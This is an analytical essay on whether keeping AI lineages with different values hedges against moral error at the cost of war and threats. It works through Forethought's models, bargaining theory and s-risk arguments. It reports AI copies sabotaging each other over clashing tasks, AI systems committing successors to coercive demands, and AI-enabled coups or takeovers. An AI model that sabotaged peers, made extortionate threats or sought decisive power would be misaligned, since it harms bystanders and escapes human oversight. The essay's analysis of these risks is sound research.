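# Conflict among AI systems with different values as a cost of diversity

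## Why diversity of AI values might bring both safety and war

Diversity of values among AI systems could protect against moral error. People may one day let AI systems run much of the world, and nobody knows for certain which values those systems should have. If they all share one set of values and it is wrong, no one with power is left to correct it. If systems with different values each hold some power, at least one is more likely to have good values. But those systems would also have different goals and the means to threaten or fight each other over them.

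*The value of moral diversity*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that diversity among those who shape the future lets them trade across moral views and probably improves their reflection, but also makes conflict more likely. The essay is about human powerholders, and its reasoning applies to AI systems only if they differ from one another roughly as people do. That is far from obvious, because AI systems learn from much the same text.

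Moral philosophers see similar benefits and risks in the diversity of ordinary communities. *The Advantages of Moral Diversity* argues that people benefit from neighbours whose priorities differ from their own, but that unchecked diversity can end in "chaos and conflict". Common principles, habits and institutions keep it in check. Much of the disagreement about AI systems is about whether anything would limit conflict among them as those institutions do among people.

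### Lineages, hedges and poles

A lineage is a series of AI systems in which each one builds or shapes the next and passes on roughly the same values. For example, a company might have each generation of its model write the training examples for the next and grade the results. If the values stay mostly the same, ten generations of that model make up one lineage, and a rival company's models make up another.

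Moral uncertainty is doubt about which moral view is correct. Hedonism, for example, holds that only pleasant experience makes a life go well, while another view holds that getting what one wants does. Today both views support curing diseases. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues that this agreement will probably break down as technology gives people more power to shape lives. A life designed only for pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any wants, which the second view would count as a poor life.

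They also doubt that further reflection would lead everyone to agree about morality. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, so people may agree now only because they started from similar views and have not yet moved far from them. If every sufficiently thoughtful AI system arrived at the same correct morality, there would be no need to maintain several value systems.

The diversity hedge is the policy of keeping several value systems in power because any single one may be wrong. As an invented example, suppose each lineage independently has a 20% chance of having good values. With five lineages, the chance that at least one has good values rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. This gain depends on independence, because five lineages that inherited the same mistake would give no more protection than one.

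Forethought calls the extra chances "shots on goal". A success is only worth much, however, if the good lineage can then act, either with its own resources or by bargaining with the others. It helps a great deal if the others' values are resource-compatible with its own, meaning that the same resources can nearly satisfy both at once.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reports a version of the hedge about human societies. Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen argue that society gains when some people develop unusual moral visions. Most of these visions will be mistaken, but a few may turn out to be advances, as early opposition to slavery did. Human societies can usually withstand the mistaken ones because few of the people who hold them command armies. A powerful AI lineage with a mistaken vision might do much more harm.

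In a unipolar world, a single actor holds decisive power. Forethought's example is a small group in a government or an AI company that uses AI to carry out a coup and then entrenches itself. A multipolar world has several powerful actors. For instance, three lineages might each control about a third of the world's computing power and weapons, with none able to overpower the other two.

These two words refer to the number of actors, which can differ from the number of value systems. Ten rulers can share the same values. Forethought makes a related point about coups, whose leaders are likely to be a close-knit group from similar backgrounds, so adding a few more of them adds little diversity. A single government could also, in principle, give weight to many value systems. Diversity works as a hedge only if values differ, but war requires separate actors, so whether we can have different values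 without separate actors is among the main things in dispute.

### Values, tasks and interests

Two AI systems can collide for at least three reasons, and evidence about one is often taken for evidence about another.

AI lineages may have different values. If one wants as much pleasure as possible and another wants as many satisfied preferences as possible, they disagree about what the world should contain, even if neither cares about itself.

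AI systems with the same values can still come into conflict when they have different tasks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one Claude model, and so with the same values, worked on the same Python software. Each was told to convert it to a different programming language and was not told about the other copies. The copies soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. Later generations of Claude often handled the clash quite differently from earlier ones, so a shared developer does not guarantee consistent behaviour either.

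AI systems with the same values may still have rival interests in the same good. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes identical aims from symmetric ones. Two teammates who can only win a prize together have identical aims. Two players who each want a prize that only one can win have symmetric aims. They are opponents, even though the same description fits both. Two copies of a system that each cared most about its own survival would also have symmetric aims.

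AI systems with identical aims can still produce a bad result. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which send drivers to the opposite side of the road. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination and reserve "conflict" for agents whose goals differ.

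Different values do not always produce rivals. Forethought imagines some powerholders who want a comfortable human civilisation in the Milky Way and care little about the rest of the universe, and others who want to fill distant galaxies with flourishing beings. These groups would have almost nothing to fight over because they want different parts of the universe.

A world with a single lineage would not automatically be peaceful, because its members could still clash over tasks, or over goods that each wanted for itself or its employer. The downside to weigh against diversity's value as a hedge is therefore only the extra conflict that differences in values bring, which is smaller than the total and harder to measure. Making each system faithful to the people it serves does not help enough, because faithful agents of people with diverging interests can still come into conflict, as Hammond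 and colleagues point out. Stefan Torges makes the same point about bargaining between powerful AI systems in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, and adds that people cannot safely leave the problem for the systems to solve.

### Why capable agents should not fight

War between capable agents is harder to explain than it looks, because fighting destroys part of what they could have divided. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard statement of this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He observes that states know before a war that it will be costly, so even when both expect to gain from fighting, they have a reason to look for a deal that gives each of them as much without the costs. An explanation of war has to show what stops them from finding such a deal.

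Suppose two lineages, A and B, contest a stock of computing hardware worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each of them 15 whatever the result. Each then expects

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 15 = 35

from war. If neither has a taste for gambling, any split that gives each at least 35 is as good as war for both and better for at least one of them. These splits, from 35–65 to 65–35, make up the bargaining range. An even split leaves each lineage 15 better off than it could expect to be after fighting. Between them they expect 70 from war and could have had 100, and the missing 30 is what the fighting burns.

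A lineage that wins the war ends up with 85 and may well be pleased, but it would have been better off taking the hardware without fighting. The loser, now at −15, would have been better off handing it over. This is what Fearon means when he calls war inefficient after the fact, even for the winner.

Suppose the prize is worth 1, A would win a war with probability $p$, and war would cost the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$. A will not accept a share below $p - c_A$, and B will not let A have more than $p + c_B$. The range between these limits has a width of $c_A + c_B$, so there is room for a deal whenever war costs anything.

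Unequal strength shifts the range of splits that both sides prefer to war, but does not narrow it. If A had an 80% chance of winning in the example, A would expect 65 from war and B would expect 5, so both would prefer any split that gave A between 65 and 95 to fighting. B would get worse terms because it is weaker, but its weakness would not by itself cause a war.

Fearon needs three assumptions for this result. Both sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Neither may prefer a gamble to a sure thing of the same average value. And the prize must be divisible. He thinks this last condition is easier to meet than it seems, because parties can add side payments or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible prizes are a form of the problem of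 keeping promises, not a separate cause of war. Fearon also mentions in passing that the puzzle disappears if a party enjoys fighting for its own sake, an exception that matters more for artificial minds than for states.

In the example, both lineages want the same hardware for the same reason. When values differ, a deal can give both sides more than they would get by dividing a fixed sum. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a hypothetical dispute between people who want to end the suffering of wild animals and deep ecologists who want to preserve wild nature. The first group could settle for removing 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists care about least and keeping some of every kind. Each side would then be certain of getting about 60% of what complete victory would have brought it, compared with an average of 50% from an even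 contest. Such a bargain is a moral trade, an exchange that each party thinks makes the world better by its own values. Differences in values can therefore give lineages a reason to trade as well as a reason to fight.

### How bargains fail

Three standard explanations account for wars that happen in spite of all this.

- Private information: each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and because it gains by exaggerating them, talk may fail to reveal which deals both would accept.
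- Inability to commit: a split that suits both sides today can fall through because one of them will have a reason to break it tomorrow and cannot bind itself not to.
- Incompatible commitments: each side binds itself to a demand before it can check what the other has done, and the two demands add up to more than there is.

Fearon's article is the usual source for private information and inability to commit. Being able to make binding commitments solves the second problem but makes incompatible commitments possible. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If both do so before either can verify the other's move, no split can meet both demands. In the example above, two lineages locked in this way would go to war for an expected 35 each, even though an even split would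 give each of them 50.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) defines costly conflict, in nearly these words, as an outcome that is worse for every party than some settlement they could have reached. Each party's outcome is judged by its own values, so a war may be costly in this sense and still leave bystanders better off than a deal between two cruel lineages would have.

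A threat is a declared intention to do harm unless another party gives way. An executed threat is the harm done because the target refused. Suppose lineage B demands 70 of the 100 and threatens to wreck A's data centres otherwise. If A gives in, B gains at A's expense but nothing is destroyed. If A refuses and B wrecks the data centres, the destruction may benefit nobody.

Threats are a separate danger from war because the threatened harm need not be related to what the threatener wants to gain. Destruction in war is mostly a by-product of trying to win, whereas a threatener chooses a harm for its effect on the target, and a lineage with very different values might not mind inflicting it. The extreme case in Moorhouse and MacAskill's Forethought essay is a powerholder who threatens to set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that would destroy the universe, to extort concessions.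 They think it rather unlikely that anyone could do so much damage alone, but warn that threats could cancel the gains from trade between moral views, or leave the world worse off than if there had been no trade.

Whether the hedge is worth this danger depends on how likely such failures are and how bad they would be. There are four main positions.

- The hedge is worth the danger, because a single wrong value system could waste nearly everything the future might hold, while conflict is a risk that the parties can reduce.
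- The danger is too great, because wars and executed threats could produce outcomes far worse than the rule of one value system that is merely mistaken.
- The danger is small, because AI systems capable of fighting a ruinous war would also be capable of finding a settlement that they all prefer to it.
- The choice is avoidable, because the parties could put many values into one settlement, for example by jointly building a successor that pursues an agreed mix of them.

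## The case that several value systems are worth the danger

The case for the diversity hedge starts from how easily a single value system could go wrong. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill rely on a claim they call "no easy eutopia": only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. Suppose classical utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, is the correct morality, and a single ruler adopts it. The ruler would still have to get right what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. A ruler who got any of these wrong could fill the galaxies with something of little value.

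Surprisingly many readers of early drafts of that essay were untroubled by this. They expected even a dictator to use superintelligent AI to work out what is good, and then do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that is too hopeful, because politicians today pick advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is mistaken. Moorhouse and MacAskill see a better chance in a world where only a minority reaches the correct moral view but can bargain with everyone else. MacAskill once estimated that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its possible value. The essay's arguments led him to raise that estimate to between 5% and 10%.

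### How a minority can get most of what it wants

The people who want a comfortable human civilisation in the Milky Way and those who want to fill the distant galaxies could each get a future close to the best possible by their own values. This would be true even if the second group were a small minority of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible wherever it can exist.

The minority has enough resources to do this because the majority barely wants what it gives up. Forethought compares the minority to a multi-millionaire who tries to buy every known Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. Some museums and sentimental owners would refuse to sell, but the collector could get most of the coins with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money.

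Groups can also be resource-compatible without dividing the universe between them. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create one society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Each group would get far more of what it values from this than from running half the universe its own way.

Such deals are harder to find when both sides have linear values, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much to them. Neither side ever has enough, so neither has anything it would readily give up. Deals can be even harder to find when the two sides' values are similar. Two groups that both prize worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Forethought's companion essay *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that the gain is also limited. If two parties with linear values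 each own a galaxy, the best compromise gives each almost everything it wants from both galaxies, which is only twice what it would have had alone.

The hedge therefore pays best when a lineage with good values shares the world with lineages that are easy to satisfy.

### Counting the chances of good values

*The value of moral diversity*, which Forethought published in April 2026 without naming an individual author, presents a model of this situation and credits it to MacAskill. The model counts powerholders, who come in three kinds, and assumes that each differs from the others about as much as two randomly chosen living people do.

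- Bodhisattvas (a Buddhist word for those who work for the good of all beings) are strongly committed to the correct values. In the essay they want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing societies.
- Rivals want the same resources for something else, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.
- Easygoers, who make up nearly everyone, want a good life in the Milky Way and care little about the rest.

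Suppose these people hold an auction for the resources of space. The easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and its neighbours, and everything further away stays cheap. Bodhisattvas and rivals divide those distant galaxies in proportion to their numbers, because each has the same wealth on average in the model. With $B$ bodhisattvas and $R$ rivals, the future has $B/(R+B)$ of its possible value. If there are no bodhisattvas or rivals, it has almost none of that value.

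Let each powerholder have a chance $p$ of being a bodhisattva and a chance $q$ of being a rival. Among $N$ powerholders, the chance that at least one person cares about the distant galaxies is $1-(1-p-q)^N$. Anyone who does care about them is a bodhisattva with probability $p/(p+q)$, so that is also the share of the distant galaxies that bodhisattvas get on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected value of the future:

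$$\frac{p}{p+q}\left[1-(1-p-q)^N\right]$$

Forethought illustrates the model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 for both bodhisattvas ($p$) and rivals ($q$). A group of 100 powerholders will almost certainly contain neither, and the expected value is about 1% of what is possible. Each extra person is another chance of finding a bodhisattva, so the expected value rises to about 9% with 1,000 powerholders and 43% with 10,000. After that the curve flattens, because someone is almost sure to want the distant galaxies already, and a newcomer who wants them is as likely to be a rival as a bodhisattva. The ceiling is $p/(p+q)$, or 50%. Going from 100,000 powerholders to a million makes the division more predictable but doesn't raise the average.

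In this model, the number of powerholders matters only because they trade. If each kept an equal share of the universe and never traded, bodhisattvas would control 0.01% of it on average, whether there were ten powerholders or ten million. With trade, the easygoers leave the distant galaxies to whoever wants them, so a single bodhisattva can end up with most of the universe. This conclusion depends on Forethought's assumption that value increases linearly with resources. Someone who thinks extra resources add less and less value has a separate reason to spread power, because a small but certain share is then worth more than a small chance of everything.

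The rate of 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration. To estimate how common bodhisattvas are, Forethought multiplies three guesses: 0.1–50% of people are committed enough to doing good, 10–50% of those would reflect in the right way, and 1–100% of those start from the right intuitions. The result ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 4. Forethought expects rivals to be roughly as common, because they too must care about distant galaxies. Because this range is so wide, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds about the same expected value, until the gains stop somewhere between 100,000 and a million powerholders.

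The hedge would be worth far less if rivals were much more common than bodhisattvas. If one person in 10,000 were a bodhisattva and one in ten were a rival, the ceiling would drop from 50% to about 0.1%, and a few dozen powerholders would be enough to reach it.

### Adding people who would destroy everything

More powerholders also means more chances of a disastrous one. Forethought adds a fourth kind of person, the destroyer, whose presence reduces the value of the future to zero. A destroyer might set off a physical catastrophe that ruins the universe, or might value expanding through space as fast as possible and start a race that wastes most of its resources. If each powerholder has a chance $d$ of being a destroyer, the expected value becomes

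$$\frac{p}{p+q}\left[(1-d)^N-(1-p-q-d)^N\right]$$

The table gives the results when bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 10,000.

| Powerholders | No destroyers | Destroyers 1 in a million | Destroyers 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% | almost 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% | almost 0 |

A small group of powerholders probably doesn't include a bodhisattva yet, so a destroyer would have little to destroy. Once the group is large, a newcomer can add almost nothing but might ruin everything. Forethought makes a "wild guess" that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million people are destroyers. If that is right, adding powerholders helps until there are about 10,000 of them and does harm after that.

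This optimum changes surprisingly little with the rate of destroyers. At the rates in the table, it is about 5,500 powerholders if destroyers are 1 in 10,000, and about 50,000 if they are 1 in 100 million. The optimum depends much more on how common bodhisattvas and rivals are. If each were 1 in 100, with one destroyer per million, it would be about 500.

Forethought gives less weight to destroyers than to the benefits of diversity, because it expects the other powerholders to see the danger coming. They could demand verifiable promises before letting a suspected destroyer leave the solar system. Overall, Forethought puts the best number of powerholders between 10,000 and a million. It suspects the true figure is higher, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of many people who seize it. It concludes that coups by small groups are an especially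 important form of concentrated power to prevent.

### From thousands of people to a handful of AI lineages

Nobody expects 10,000 independent AI lineages. If lineages were like people drawn at random, and bodhisattvas and rivals each made up 1 in 10,000, five lineages would on average achieve only 0.05% of the possible value, which is five times as much as one lineage would.

The general pattern in this argument carries over better than its specific numbers. Adding another party adds little once there are a few times $1/(p+q)$ of them, so a handful is enough if good values are fairly common among lineages. If each lineage had a 20% chance of having the right values and a 20% chance of being a rival, one lineage would achieve 20% of the possible value on average, two would achieve 32%, and five 46%, close to the ceiling of 50%.

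There is some reason to hope for rates like these, because AI developers deliberately train their systems to hold chosen values, whereas nobody chose the values of the people who hold power. But the hedge works only if each system's values are right or wrong independently of the others', and developers who train on similar text and consult similar moral opinions may all make the same mistake. People building such a hedge could do better than chance by choosing lineages that differ from one another, but they would first need a way to tell whether two lineages have different values or only express the same values differently.

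It is also unclear whether most lineages would be easygoing. People are easy to satisfy because more food or comfort soon stops mattering to them. An AI system trained to get as much of something as possible might never reach that point. Forethought thinks even people's desire for resources may grow once they have satisfied their ordinary wants.

If nearly everyone wants the distant galaxies, trade can still help in another way, described in Forethought's essay on moral public goods. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as some good that everyone shares, such as civilisations of happy people, and cares nothing for anyone else's simulations. Acting alone, each spends everything on simulations. If they all agree to fund the shared good instead, each gets a million times as much of something worth a thousandth as much, and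 so is a thousand times better off.

This cooperation works only if the number of parties is at least $1/m$, where $m$ is the value each party places on the shared good relative to its own favourite project. A million parties can therefore cooperate on something they hardly care about, while five lineages would each have to value the shared good at least a fifth as much as their own projects. Each would also prefer to let the other four fund it, and Forethought finds this problem surprisingly hard to solve by voluntary contract. It therefore recommends spreading power widely while keeping a government that can tax people for the goods they vote for, and warns against a world of millions of independent states. Applied to AI, that advice favours having many value systems but weighs against giving each its own sovereign territory and army.

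The most plausible benefit of having a small number of lineages is better reflection. A lone dictator might hear only from people and AI systems that depend on the dictator's favour, while several powerholders with different outlooks can safely contradict each other. Forethought thinks most of this gain comes from moving from one powerholder to somewhere between ten and a hundred, or from one uniform group to several different ones. A powerholder with unusual values might also develop the best case for them and persuade the others that they had overlooked something important. None of this happens if each powerholder talks only to their own friends and flattering AI systems.

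### Misaligned agents that check each other

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible, so people should manage misalignment by spreading it across many different systems. They define this "agentic neurodivergence" as competition among AI systems that are not fully aligned with people and whose goals are unrelated or only partly overlap. No one system should be able to dominate, and if one becomes harmful, the systems closest to human interests should join forces against it.

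Their impossibility proof draws on results by Gödel and Turing, which show that no general method can predict everything a sufficiently powerful program will do. This rules out a universal guarantee of safety, although it does not show that any particular system will behave badly. Even so, ordinary doubt about whether alignment has worked is reason enough to hedge.

The argument about numbers matters more here. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues point out that the chance of every agent being harmful falls exponentially as independent agents are added. If three agents each have a 10% chance of being harmful, there is a 0.1% chance that all of them are, but a 27% chance that at least one is. With ten agents, the chance of at least one rises to 65%, so diversity makes people safer only if the good agents can restrain a harmful one. If attack is easier than defence, adding agents makes things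 worse, as adding powerholders eventually does in Forethought's model with destroyers.

King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) describes a test in which language models debated questions such as how to stop the exploitation of nature, "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". A human expert tried to provoke a group of commercial models that included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a second group, made up of open models that anyone can download, two of the models did the provoking. The commercial models' comments fell into at most 5 clusters of meaning, while the open models' fell into more than 12. The report concludes that the commercial models were hard to push into harmful positions but would also be harder to correct if they were already off course, and that the open models formed a more resilient ecosystem.

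The experiment gives that conclusion little support. The groups faced different provocateurs, so the models' own character may not explain the whole difference. Two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with the provocateurs, which suggests that agents able to talk a system out of a bad position could also talk it out of a good one. The debates also gave the models nothing to seize or defend. The results show how far models' opinions spread and shift, but not whether one AI system could stop another from taking over a data centre.

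When critics say that competing AI systems would be unstable, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues answer that competition keeps the whole system stable, as diversity does in natural ecosystems. The peer-reviewed version in *PNAS Nexus*, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), adds that a central controller would not solve the problem, because it would be one more agent whose behaviour nobody could guarantee. This is a fair point against trusting a single overseer. But ecosystems survive the loss of many of their members, and that kind of stability would be inadequate for AI systems if one of five lineages were occasionally destroyed, along with the people who depend on it.

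### The instability of having one ruler

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on decentralised technology, accepts that having several powerful AI systems could be unstable. Any of them might attempt a takeover at any time, and competition could trap everyone in arrangements that nobody wants. But the essay argues that concentrated power has dangers of the same kind. An organisation with total control would attract ruthless people who fight to run it. It would also be a single target for attack and extortion, and fewer outsiders would be looking for signs that its AI was deceiving it.

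Its best argument is that the transition to a single ruler could start a war. Several states already have weapons that could destroy civilisation, and if one of them seemed about to gain permanent control through AI, the others might strike first. A single ruler would have to emerge from today's multipolar world, so a fair comparison must count the risk of that war against the unipolar option. The argument is weaker if one project could win before its rivals noticed, and it does little to show whether a world of several AI powers would stay peaceful for long.

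The Foresight essay suggests that lasting peace could come from checks and balances and from technology for cooperation, such as AI agents that can read each other's code to confirm that a partner will keep its commitments. Much of this does not yet exist, and the essay claims only that multipolar futures deserve more attention than they get.

Forcing everyone to accept one set of values could cause unrest too. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues worry that AI systems built to a single moral standard could provoke resistance and destabilise institutions in societies that will keep disagreeing about morality. This concern is about how people react to AI, not about conflict between AI systems, but it is a reason to doubt that uniform values bring calm.

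### The war missing from the model

Forethought's essay lists conflict among the downsides of diversity, but its calculations include only the danger of a lone destroyer. They leave out wars between groups and bargains that fail because two sides make incompatible demands. An auction presupposes that a bidder who loses a galaxy will accept the result and not try to take it by force. Since all of the model's gain from having several value systems comes from trade, if trade broke down into fighting, that gain would be lost on top of the damage from the fighting.

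This gap matters most when there are only a few powerful parties, which is the relevant case for AI. Even at the highest rate Forethought considers, the chance that five lineages include a destroyer is only about 1 in 2,000. But five lineages also form ten pairs that could go to war, even if none of them wants destruction for its own sake.

A defender of the hedge can answer that a serious risk of ruin is worth taking for a good chance of something better if a single ruler would probably waste nearly everything. This assumes that nothing could be worse than an empty or ruined universe, as in Forethought's model, which sets the value of a world with a destroyer at zero. The argument is much weaker if lineages might carry out threats to create suffering, because that could make the future worse than an empty one.

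## The case that threats and war could cost more than the hedge gains

The case against the hedge is that powerful agents with different values might cause suffering to put pressure on each other, and that the harm could outweigh the benefit of a higher chance of good values.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, is the organisation most closely associated with this worry. Its research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, counts coercion as well as destructive war among the failures of cooperation that advanced AI might bring. DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* uses the term "s-risk" for a risk of suffering so vast that it would matter even on the scale of the whole future. Such suffering could result if AI systems with different goals failed to reach a compromise and started creating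 things their opponents hate, even though none of them wanted the harm for its own sake.

Moorhouse and MacAskill share part of this worry, and warn that threats could make even a future rich in moral trade worse than extinction.

### How indifference gives leverage

In their example, Bob cares a lot about animal mistreatment and Alice doesn't. Alice can therefore threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over resources, which she would spend on things he considers worthless.

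Suppose Bob has 100 units of resources and Alice demands 40. If he refuses, she will harm animals in a way he considers as bad as losing 60 units. Giving in leaves him with 60, and refusing leaves him with the equivalent of 40 if she carries out the threat. Both outcomes are worse for him than if Alice had never existed. He keeps all 100 only if he refuses and she backs down.

Alice's threat makes Bob worse off than before if he refuses, whereas he could refuse an ordinary trade and be no worse off.

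Her leverage comes from the difference in their values. If she cared about animals as much as he does, carrying out the threat would hurt her too, and he would have good reason to think she was bluffing. Such a threat can work even between two lineages that agree on most things, as long as one hates some outcome that the other can easily produce and doesn't mind.

The same indifference makes moral trade possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill hope that if most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, the few who do care could pay the rest a modest sum to treat those minds better. But a majority that knows what the minority would pay could also threaten to treat the minds worse. Whether the minority is buying better treatment or giving in to a threat depends on what the majority would have done if nobody had been willing to pay, which can be hard to establish.

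A group may not need to start out indifferent. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill points out that some groups could modify themselves, or commit in advance, to produce what others regard as bad unless those others made concessions. People can do this only to a limited extent, but an AI that designs its successor might do it deliberately.

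Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to withhold something good that she could easily provide. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay on trade, considers these threats less worrying than threats of a specific harm, because the latter usually give more leverage for the same resources. It adds that the law today protects people far less against threats to withhold a large benefit than against threats of harm.

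### Harm designed for its victim

In the earlier example of two lineages contesting computing hardware, even a war that burned all 100 units would have destroyed only what they were fighting over. An executed threat can do worse, because the threatener picks whatever the victim hates most. If the victim cares above all about preventing suffering, the most effective threat is to cause suffering, and the animals or digital minds that undergo it may have had no part in the dispute.

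DiGiovanni acknowledges that AI systems would have an incentive to avoid an outcome worse for all of them, but thinks the familiar causes of war between rational parties would apply to them too. For example, a threatener might misjudge how determined its target is to refuse, or might have given up the ability to back down to make its threat convincing.

If every lineage were indifferent to suffering, none could gain leverage by creating it. Adding one that cares about suffering gives the others a reason to create it, or at least to prepare to. Adding a lineage with good values, as the hedge is meant to do, could therefore make the worst outcomes more likely. That lineage would also be the most eager to prevent them, so the net effect depends on how well it could defend itself and those it cares about.

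How much suffering is possible depends partly on whether digital beings can suffer, which philosophers disagree about. Many of the worst scenarios involve enormous numbers of these beings. If they can't suffer, threateners would have to use living creatures, which are much harder to produce in such numbers.

### What a small share of resources can do

Forethought illustrates the danger with a simple calculation. Suppose 1% of all resources goes into executed threats of the worst kind, and the other 99% is put to the best possible use. If a unit of bad counts as much as a unit of good, the total is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so the threats have cost only 2 percentage points. If a unit of bad outweighs a unit of good a hundredfold, the total is

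0.99 − (100 × 0.01) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

and the future is slightly worse than nothing, even though almost all of it is perfect.

More generally, let $t$ be the share of resources that goes into executed threats, $w$ the weight of a unit of bad relative to a unit of good, and $g$ the fraction of possible value that the remaining resources achieve. The future is then worth $g(1-t) - wt$, which falls to zero when

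$$t = \frac{g}{g+w}$$

The table shows what share of the future executed threats would have to take up to cancel out everything good. The first case assumes the rest of the future is perfect, and the second assumes it achieves 10% of what is possible, the top of MacAskill's estimate.

| Weight of bads | Rest of the future perfect | Rest of the future at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 9% | 1% |
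| 100 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01% |

A small chance of large threats has the same effect on the expected value as a small amount of threats that is certain to occur. With a weight of 100, a one-in-ten chance that threats consume 10% of all resources again brings the expected value to −0.01.

MacAskill's estimate doesn't include any of this. The essay sets s-risks aside, which he calls "a big caveat" in Forethought's summary of it. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explains that the series left out negative futures to keep its argument focused, not because he or MacAskill thinks they are very unlikely. So the estimate is a useful guide to how much trade might achieve, but it can't show that trade is worth the risk of threats.

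The hundredfold weight is only an illustration, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Someone might give bads extra weight because they think preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, or because agony may take far fewer resources to produce than anything good enough to make up for it. Someone who rejects both reasons would count the threats in Forethought's example as a loss of 2 percentage points, which is small compared with the rise from 20% to 46% that five lineages could bring in the previous section's example.

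### Which moral views are most sensitive to threats

How much executed threats would matter also depends on how the correct moral view adds up value. On an unbounded view, value keeps growing as more resources go to good uses, whereas on a view that is bounded above, value has a limit, and more good things add almost nothing once there are enough of them.

A bounded view can combine good and bad things in two ways. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the limit to the result. Separate aggregation applies one limit to the goods and another (or none) to the bads, then adds the results. Suppose a world contains 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad. A joint view treats it like a world with 9 units of good and nothing bad. A separate view gives the tenth unit of good very little weight, because the world is already near the limit for goods, but gives the first unit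 of bad almost full weight.

This makes separate aggregation extremely sensitive to bads. Forethought imagines a view on which a very good civilisation around a single star achieves half of all possible value. If the view treats goods and bads symmetrically, one star's worth of bads does at least half of the greatest possible harm. A civilisation that filled all 10²² reachable stars would then fall below half of the possible value if one part in 10²² of it were bad.

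The next table gives the conclusions Moorhouse and MacAskill reach when they assume that executed threats take up a small but meaningful share of resources. A "mostly great" future is one that achieves at least half of the possible value.

| The correct moral view | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Bounded above, joint aggregation, bads not much heavier than goods | Mostly great |
| Bounded above, joint aggregation, bads much heavier | Probably not mostly great |
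| Bounded above, separate aggregation, with a limit on bads at least as large as the limit on goods | No better than nothing |
| Bounded above, separate aggregation, with no limit on bads or a far larger one | Probably worse than nothing |
| Unbounded, bads not much heavier | Uncertain |
| Unbounded, bads much heavier | Probably not mostly great |

Only the first kind of view fares well, and Forethought considers it narrow and rather implausible. On such a view, if the goods and bads in millions of galaxies exactly cancelled out, adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

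The unbounded view in the fifth row is uncertain mainly because parties with linear values have little to offer each other in trade, a problem that has little to do with threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if value-destroying threats could be prevented, linear views would be the only ones on which trade failed to produce a mostly great future.

The results for separate aggregation are weaker evidence against diversity than they look. If one bad star in 10²² is enough to ruin a future, a world with several lineages does badly, but so does nearly any large civilisation, including one under a single well-meaning ruler who made a few mistakes. The evidence is stronger on views where the harm keeps growing with the number of threats carried out, because preventing most of them would still help a great deal.

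Nobody knows which view is correct, and Forethought shows that how someone handles this uncertainty can reverse the decision. It compares two gambles. The cautious one gives a 90% chance of a very good but modest civilisation, a 5% chance of the best possible future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one gives a 70% chance of the best possible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst possible future.

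Suppose someone finds three views equally plausible, one of which counts the worst future as 10,000 times as bad as the best one is good. If all three views are put on the same scale, with extinction at 0 and the best future at 1, the cautious gamble is worth about 0.5 and the ambitious one about −333, a ranking determined by the most pessimistic view alone.

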